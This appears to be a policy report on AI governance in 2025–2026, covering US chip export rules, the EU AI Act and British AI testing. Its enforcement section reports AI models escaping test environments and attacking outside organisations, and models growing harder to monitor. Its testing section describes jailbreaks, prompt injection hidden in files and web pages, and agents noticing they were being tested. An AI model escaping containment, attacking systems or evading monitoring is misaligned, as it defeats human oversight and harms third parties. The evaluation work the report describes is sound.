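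The order did not exempt anyone from export controls, so a customer might still need a licence for the chips in its package. A buyer that takes everything from one group of suppliers will also find it harder to replace any single part later. Buying a full package suits a country starting with very little, but a country such as South Korea, which has its own chip and software companies, has more to lose. The administration seems to have noticed this concern, since Kratsios announced in New Delhi an effort to fit foreign products into the packages.

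The Trump administration dealt with the Gulf states one by one. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned five gigawatts of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Under the diffusion framework, the country's basic allowance would have been about 50,000 chips over three years.

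In return, the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those it was building at home, and to tighten its safeguards against chips reaching China. The diffusion framework had not required foreign buyers to invest in the United States, as Tom's Hardware noted in comparing it with the chip rules Washington was considering in early 2026.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42, the Emirati company behind the campus, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. These chips are much more powerful than the H100s used to describe the old limits. The approvals are stronger evidence of delivery than the headline figures for the campus, though they only permit sales.

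These bilateral deals gave the two Gulf states far more than the old system would have, and faster. They also favour countries with money to invest in the United States. Lithuania, for example, can't offer to build data centres in Texas, so replacing published quotas with private bargaining did not obviously make the system fairer to smaller allies.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched its supply-chain group, Pax Silica, in December 2025. Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists the seven signatories of its first declaration as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The group has grown since, and far more countries signed the pro-growth statement of June 2026.

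A smaller core of countries went further in November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the original seven plus India, Qatar and the UAE. These three had all been in the diffusion framework's middle group. None of the ten is an EU member, although the chip industry depends on European lithography machines.

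The declaration sets up five working groups to coordinate the protection of technology and infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but says it is unclear how they will be financed or monitored. Even if all the money arrives, it will be far less than the $40 billion that the EU pledged to spend on chips.

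So far Pax Silica has gained members, held meetings and issued statements. It could still help to catch smuggled chips, although Malaysia and Thailand, two suspected smuggling routes, did not sign the November declaration. Membership does not exempt a country from American export controls, as Singapore found that month.

### The rules in late 2026

BIS sent a draft of the promised replacement for the diffusion framework to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A new rule did not take effect until 19 November 2026.

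The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's main parts. The rule formally removes most of the diffusion framework, including the country quotas and the control on model weights. It restores the earlier licence requirements for arms-embargoed countries and for the country groups that include the Gulf states. It also adds a licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS fears that chips sold there may end up in China.

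The rules also cover remote access, in which a Chinese company that can't import chips rents them in a data centre elsewhere. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which is small for a commercial data centre. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) presents the measure as closing a loophole in the existing limits on physical shipments.

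The hypothetical Polish company is better off under these rules. It can buy its 60,000 chips on the same terms as its German competitor, as long as neither rents too much of the capacity to Chinese customers. A Singaporean company is worse off than it was under the suspension, despite its government's early support for Pax Silica. News of the San Francisco Declaration, which Singapore signed, appeared on the day BIS filed the rule.

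In the five countries, sales to qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States need no licence, only reports from the seller. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. BIS may have sound reasons for this exception, since it can question an American company more easily, but it encourages Malaysians to rent from American firms instead of owning the hardware.

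In May 2025, while repeal of the old framework was pending, another analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted extra controls on Malaysia and Thailand and warned that repeal might move the problem rather than solve it. That looks right. If chips can leak through third countries, any American government that wants to keep them from China will end up treating friendly countries differently according to how much it trusts them. The current approach affects fewer countries and has no fixed quotas, which is an improvement for most allies, but it is also less consistent. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export some chips directly to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

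The November rule is interim, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Companies in the five countries have good reason to comment.

### Does selling more meet the allies' concerns?

The administration argues that allies wanted American technology and can now have it, which is a good answer to concerns about exclusion. Seventeen EU countries no longer face a quota, and the UAE may be able to build larger data centres than the old framework would have easily allowed. Poorer countries have gained less so far because they need the financing that the export programme promises more than permission to buy.

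Chip exports have a mixed effect on technological dependence. A country that owns chips is safer than one that uses a foreign model over the internet, because the American government cannot switch the chips off by ending a licence. But every new data centre brings software, trained staff and future orders tied to the same supplier. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, Kenton Thibaut argues that the American plan is generally designed to create dependence on American products. Her colleague Iria Puyosa expects some developing countries to hesitate before relying further on a power that seems uninterested in their needs.

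Still, refusing to buy American chips is rarely sensible. Buchanan said in 2025 that Chinese chips had not caught up in quality, and a country would need a long time to develop its own. It might do better to buy American chips without the complete package, so that it can get models and applications elsewhere. Countries could also bargain together over the terms of supply. Brookings argues that middle powers can preserve their choices if they act collectively. They could reasonably start by asking for guaranteed notice before new licence requirements, which would have helped Singapore.

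Selling allies more chips does very little to reduce cross-border risk. Washington's conditions on chip sales mainly address theft, smuggling and Chinese access. If a company in Porto buys more GPUs, that does not make a hospital in Lisbon safer from an attacker using an American model. Extra computing power could help a government test models and defend its networks, but only if the government uses some of it for those purposes.

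The abandoned framework went a little further by restricting where companies could train the most powerful closed models, requiring secure storage for their weights and barring trusted operators from supporting unlawful surveillance. American officials chose these conditions without giving allies a vote. But a stolen model can harm any country, so secure storage would have protected people in Poland as well as the United States. When the United States dropped the framework, most allies gained easier access to chips but lost some protection that few had mentioned in their complaints.

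## The EU's AI Act and American pressure to loosen it

American chip rules affect other countries because those countries need American hardware. The EU can influence American developers in a similar way, since they must follow its law to sell to its roughly 450 million people. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. It sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that estimates whether someone can repay a loan, and requires developers to ensure that chatbot users are told they are talking to a machine. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including frontier models.

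Since early 2025, the Trump administration has pressed the EU to loosen its technology rules. In July 2026 the EU delayed a large part of the AI Act, but it kept to its timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, which are the ones that matter most to the leading American labs.

### What a frontier developer has to do

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the law to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is. A Californian company with no European office would be covered if it sold access to a frontier model to customers in Paris, and moving its servers or headquarters would not exempt it.

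Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* says the law presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That threshold is a tenth of the one at which the Biden administration's abandoned framework began to control model weights. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and change the threshold as technology improves.

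The EU AI Act's *Article 55* then gives the Californian company four further duties:

- It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something dangerous.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
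- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These risks include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Act legally requires the developer to consider the risks to Europeans and to tell a European regulator when something goes badly wrong. This gives a hospital in Lisbon a safeguard that no summit declaration offered, but the Act does not extend it to a hospital in Britain or Brazil. The reports go to European authorities, and a government outside the EU would have to arrange with them to see anything confidential.

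If the company breaks these rules intentionally or through negligence, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 101*). The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The AI Office can also demand that a company withdraw a model from the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai), which a large developer might well fear more than the fine.

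### The code of practice

The Act gives little detail on how much testing is enough. To fill the gap, the Commission published a code of practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter calls for independent evaluation in many cases. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the Act requires "without undue delay". Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to fifteen for some other harms.

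Companies must meet their duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign the code. Those that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. They therefore have a much stronger incentive to sign than they had to make the promises in Seoul, although signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

About 26 companies initially signed the code, according to Kroet (2025). The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, along with European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach", TechInformed reports. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025).

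Kaplan's complaint about scope has some merit, because lawmakers never voted on the code's details. But Meta could still follow the Act by its own methods, so by refusing to sign, it mainly gave up the simplest way of proving compliance. A bigger weakness is that no Chinese companies appear in TechInformed's account of the early signatories. Strong Chinese open-weight models are available in Europe, and their developers have less to lose there than an American company with billions in European sales.

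### Cost, fairness and speed

Vance's speech in Paris contained the main American complaints: European rules cost too much, bear down on American companies and slow innovation.

Estimates of the cost of complying with the Act vary widely. When the Commission proposed it in 2021, it estimated that a supplier of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having someone verify the result. The total is roughly 5–9% of the system's value. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies produced the underlying estimates by listing the tasks a company would have to perform, estimating the hours and multiplying by wages.

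The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. It took an overhead of about 17% from the same study and applied it to forecasts of AI spending. CEPS researchers objected that this overhead applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority, and only to companies that had none of the required practices in place.

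The objection seems right, so €31 billion is much too high an estimate of the cost of what the Commission proposed. But the lower figure, which multiplies hours by wages, leaves out the cost of delayed launches and products that companies decide not to sell. Both estimates also came before lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models, so neither measures what a frontier developer pays. If the Californian company with a €20 billion turnover hired 100 specialists at €300,000 each solely for compliance, it would spend €30 million a year, or 0.15% of turnover. Vance's worry about small firms applies much better to a start-up selling recruitment software.

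The text of the AI Act only weakly supports the charge that it unfairly targets American companies. The same computing threshold applies to Mistral in Paris and OpenAI in San Francisco, and American companies are affected more often because they build more of the frontier models that Europeans use. Enforcement could still be unfair if the AI Office pursued only the companies that answer its letters. American signatories would then have reason to complain that Chinese developers could avoid enforcement by ignoring them.

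The effect on innovation is the hardest to measure. Meta withheld a new model from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but that dispute mainly concerned data protection. Some American companies face similar duties in more than one jurisdiction, and mutual recognition could reduce that duplication while keeping the safeguards.

### Tariff threats and the joint statement

The Trump administration has backed up its complaints with trade threats. In February 2025 the president signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that he considered unfair to American companies. The most direct move against the AI Act came that April, when Bloomberg reported that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the draft code of practice, which the Commission published despite the objection.

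In the joint trade statement of 21 August 2025, the United States agreed to cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15%, and the EU promised to buy American chips and tighten security. The two sides also agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic.

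The AI Act does not appear in the statement. The omission was probably deliberate, because the EU promised to respond to American concerns about other laws by name, including its carbon border charge and deforestation rules. The phrase about digital barriers was vague enough for Washington to read it as a promise to revisit technology rules and for Brussels to disagree.

Four days later Trump threatened chip export restrictions and further tariffs against countries that kept digital taxes or digital regulations he disliked. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. European officials have held to this position since. They will explain their rules to American negotiators and may simplify them for their own reasons, but they say they will not negotiate domestic law in a trade deal.

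American pressure continued in November 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the American trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named several, including Mistral and SAP. Most of these demands concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms and competition rather than the AI Act. But they gave the Commission reason to think that enforcing any technology law against an American company could bring retaliation against an unrelated European industry.

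After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weaker Trump would be easier to persuade, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Commission President von der Leyen expected this to take time.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act. On 19 November the Commission proposed pausing the Act's rules for high-risk systems as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify several digital laws.

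Under the proposal, the new start date for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems would follow a transition period that began once technical standards were ready, and would be no later than 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the final deal set fixed dates instead. Negotiators had hoped to finish in April 2026, but disagreed about products that already had their own EU safety laws, according to Mondaq.

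Parliament approved the deal on 16 June (the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
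| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

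The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changes dates in the Act, extends concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones, and softens a duty to train staff in AI. It also exempts industrial machinery from most of the Act and requires the Commission to write matching safety requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

Other changes are stricter. The regulation adds the ban in the last row of the table and gives the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. ChatGPT would be one example. An American company may prefer one regulator in Brussels to 27 national ones, but it also loses the chance that a national regulator will be too busy to investigate.

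### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

The official explanation is that companies could not reasonably follow rules whose technical details did not exist. Standards turn a phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" into something an engineer can test, and Europe's standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline. The regulation also cites member states' delays in setting up their supervisory systems. A European Parliament briefing found that only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their main contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

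These delays are well documented and explain why the EU needed more time for the high-risk rules, but they don't explain everything in the omnibus. If missing standards had been the only concern, the EU could have kept the Commission's original design, in which the rules would start sooner if the standards were ready sooner. Missing standards also didn't require concessions for larger companies or special treatment for machinery.

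European industry had asked for much of this. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. Two months later Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness shaped the Commission's agenda, recommended pausing the high-risk rules. The last obstacle to a deal was the treatment of regulated products, which concerns European manufacturers more than Californian labs. But the company heads did not get the pause they had also wanted for general-purpose models.

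The evidence that American pressure influenced the EU is mostly timing and reports from Brussels. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering changes to the Act under pressure from large technology companies and the American government, and that officials had been discussing adjustments with the Trump administration. Several American companies also benefit from the delay because they sell software for recruitment, credit and other high-risk uses.

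But American pressure was probably not the main cause of the delay. The American mission had protested against the rules for frontier models, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The proposal did not satisfy the Americans either, since Lutnick made his demand about steel five days after it came out.

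The missing standards probably made some delay unavoidable, and European industry had the most influence over who else would benefit. American pressure helped Europeans who already wanted lighter rules. Without it, the EU would most likely still have delayed the high-risk rules, perhaps with fewer other changes. This is a judgment about motives, and evidence of private conversations between trade negotiators could change it.

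### Computing plans

The EU's turn towards growth also involves a lot of building. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026) reports that EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, where von der Leyen again raised the seven planned gigafactories and put the cost of the wider goal of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more. Nobody has yet committed most of that money.

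At the end of the month, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, proposed a blueprint for Europe to aim for 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030 and concentrate on areas such as health, manufacturing and robotics, according to EUbusiness (2026). Europe already has strong companies in several of these fields, so concentrating on them seems more realistic than trying to outspend American labs on frontier models.

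The plans respond to worries about technological dependence, which grew after the loss of two Anthropic models in June 2026. They will reduce that dependence only partly, because the gigafactories, like Noetra's cluster in Japan, will presumably run mostly on Nvidia chips. More computing capacity also will not by itself bring the high-risk rules into force sooner or give the AI Office more staff.

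### Enforcement up to December 2026

On 20 July 2026, the Commission adopted procedural rules for investigations, including rules on how it can access models to evaluate them, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). Its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August, and it can now request documents, test models, order changes and impose fines.

Events had already shown why these powers might be useful. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. If so, Brussels got no earlier warning than the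 public did, despite the duty to report incidents.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It expected providers to have their documents ready and asked extra questions of those whose models posed systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

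In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-outs. Uuk writes that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, also urged AI companies to release new models only after they pass safety tests.

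A formal case would face a legal problem, because the Act may not cover these incidents. Lawyers raised this doubt within days, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they go on the market. Yet Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development. The Commission would have a fairly strong case if the models were already on sale in Europe when they escaped. If they were unreleased prototypes, the wording would favour the companies, and the EU would have found a serious gap in the Act, because an unreleased model can still attack a hospital.

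By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked the companies for information and was assessing their replies.

The AI Office also has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain, a think tank that favours strong enforcement, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. In November, Pour Demain and other groups warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depended on developers' own declarations. They asked for the means to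 verify claims about computing use and test results.

The Commission can also use other laws. In January 2026, it opened a formal investigation of X under its law on online platforms over sexual images made with the Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the AI Act is better suited to a frontier model that escapes during testing. A formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic would test whether the Commission is willing to use the Act against a leading American company while Washington is threatening tariffs.

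## How Britain and Japan joined growth plans to shared testing and reporting

Britain and Japan both want AI to spread quickly through their economies, and neither has copied the EU's binding rules for frontier models. They have relied more on technical cooperation to earn other countries' trust. Britain built a large state testing institute, while Japan led the G7's effort to have companies publicly explain how they manage risk. Both belong to an international network of institutes that has tested models together. Nearly all of this depends on the consent of the model developers, and many British legislators no longer think voluntary cooperation is enough.

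### Britain's growth plan and its institute

The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the British government, which took up all 50 of his recommendations in January 2025. Besides the special zones for data centres, the plan called for a twentyfold increase in publicly owned AI computing power by 2030, a national library of public data for researchers and companies, and a unit to support British AI firms. It also called for regulators to report each year on how they had helped innovation, and recommended that the government keep expanding its AI safety testing institute.

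That institute grew out of a taskforce that Britain set up in 2023 with £100 million. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit where Britain refused to sign the joint statement. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. The new name suited the US government, but most of the institute's technical work on frontier models continued.

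AISI has no legal right to see a model, so it relies on developers agreeing to give it access, usually shortly before launch. Its staff measure the model's dangerous abilities and try to break its safeguards. They then report their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to launch.

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to do some of their testing together. Their institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, looking mainly at biology, hacking and software development. On a set of 40 public hacking challenges, the American testers found that Sonnet solved 32.5% and o1 solved 45%. They also got round Sonnet's safeguards in most of their attempts. The developers learned of the results in time to act, but the institutes published them about four weeks after Sonnet's launch and two weeks after o1's,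 which was too late for foreign governments that relied on the public reports.

The cooperation continued under the Trump administration. In 2025 the American institute found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These are good examples of what voluntary testing can do, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in fixing the flaws. A finding that called for a six-month delay would have been a harder test of the voluntary approach.

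By autumn 2026 Britain had to negotiate to keep its pre-release access to the most powerful AI models. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes weeks of talks with the companies and the American government "to retain access". The talks succeeded, and AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists, was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But ministers probably did not regard access as secure, since they spent weeks negotiating to keep it. AISI also now seems to depend on Washington's goodwill as well as the companies'.

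### The complaint in Parliament

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, it had not introduced such a bill.

Pressure grew after OpenAI's agent escaped from its test environment in July 2026. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) reported that month that more than 125 British lawmakers supported a campaign by the group ControlAI for the government to recognise superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, complained that Britain relied completely on American and Chinese models. She asked for both guardrails and serious investment in British AI.

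The fullest criticism came in November from a cross-party committee of the House of Commons. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the members praise AISI's work but point out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation, they argue, does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. They list ten gaps in British policy, including:

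- no definition of how much risk is acceptable
- no legal power to obtain access to models
- no duty to report incidents
- no power to stop a release
- weak protection for whistleblowers.

The committee accepts the government's economic aims. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, and calculates that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI on that scale unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. The link between regulation and trust is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Many people use products they distrust, as the Public First poll found with American models.

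The government has responded partly by keeping its options open. In a September letter to the committee's chair, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) instead described a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

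Narayan's October statement had more substance. He said Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks. The government would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, explore how British hardware expertise could help verify claims about AI development, and consider ways to identify and report near misses under a cybersecurity bill before Parliament. He also described two pilot programmes in which officials had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments and other public bodies. This defensive work gives Britain a practical reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

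The government then went further than the statement had suggested. It tabled an amendment to the cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece from 24 October. The power would apply where an essential service, such as an energy company, depended on a developer's model. Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine the clause and that extra rules could delay British access to the best models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

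Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair, since a power this broad deserves more scrutiny than a late amendment receives. Her figures are weaker evidence for her case. Britain had no frontier AI law during the period they cover, so something else must have caused the British delays. The gap between Britain and the much more heavily regulated EU is also only four percentage points. Still, a company that voluntarily gives AISI early access might become more guarded once the same officials can penalise it.

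### The international network

Britain's institute also works through a network that the United States founded in November 2024. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

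The network has published three joint testing exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models in each of two strands |
| Tests | School maths, reading, knowledge in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking | Agents facing fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking |
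| American part | Joint leader | Helped with analysis | None |

### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They chose easy public ones because they wanted to learn how to test together rather than discover anything about the model.

Even so, their first results on school maths problems differed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported a score of 89.9% from Singapore's test and 96.4% from the American one. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers and traced the gap to small differences in how their software picked out the final answer and how long an answer it allowed. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and Britain's was 94.8%. If a law had set a pass mark of 95%, the same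 model would at first have passed the American test and failed Singapore's because of these software differences.

The gap on a reading test had a different cause. The model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's, on a scale that combines how many right answers a model finds with how few wrong ones it gives. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions. No team had made a mistake, but the American score shows what the model can do for someone who puts in effort, while the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. For a dangerous ability, the higher score usually matters more, because a determined attacker will put in that effort too.

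### Ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards still work when the user does not write in English. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks" (prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its safety training). Singapore ran them all on Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another AI model graded the answers, and then native speakers from the institutes graded them again. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), does not show which model produced which results.

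On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English. They were weakest on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Surprisingly, the models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

The grading model's verdicts differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The grading model often accepted answers that began with a warning but then helped. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The tested model's answer mentioned legal issues but also explained what the sample would need. The grading model passed this answer, but a human grader failed it.

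Translation caused problems that correct grammar could not fix. Canada's graders judged the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired under Canadian law in 2016, so a prompt meant to get the model to infringe copyright no longer did so. Most languages also had few graders, and the reported results come from a single run. Vij and colleagues therefore call the findings indicative, which seems right.

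Britain led a separate strand on hacking. It ran Mistral Large through Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, and a French benchmark with 13,000 prompts, while Japan and South Korea translated material to test whether language affected the results. The members agreed on prompts and software before starting, which saved much of the checking that the first exercise had needed, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

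### Testing agents

In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. The network published the first results in July 2025 alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. A third group tested whether the agent noticed a risk by itself, such as a password in one of the tweets it had to post. Each agent received 156 tasks per language and used simulated tools so that no one came to harm.

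The agents did much worse than the chatbots had in the second exercise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for a larger closed model and 23% for a smaller open-weight one. Not all the failures involved dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not work its tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The results still suggest that safeguards designed for conversation work poorly when a model acts as an agent.

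Comparing languages was harder than before because the testers had to translate computer code as well as prompts. Sometimes they translated a name in the task but not in the matching tool, which then stopped working. Some agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One agreed to create a fake identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number, but added that people should use such simulations responsibly. It is hard to know whether it would have done the same in a real case. The two grading models' ratings differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language, and were usually more lenient.

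In the hacking strand, led by Britain, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models on 40 difficult puzzles from Cybench and 79 easier ones from another benchmark. They changed one setting at a time to see what affected the results. Most changes to the instructions and tools made no significant difference. More randomness in the answers worsened one model's results but not the other's. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, so a government can make a model look capable or harmless by choosing which puzzles to set.

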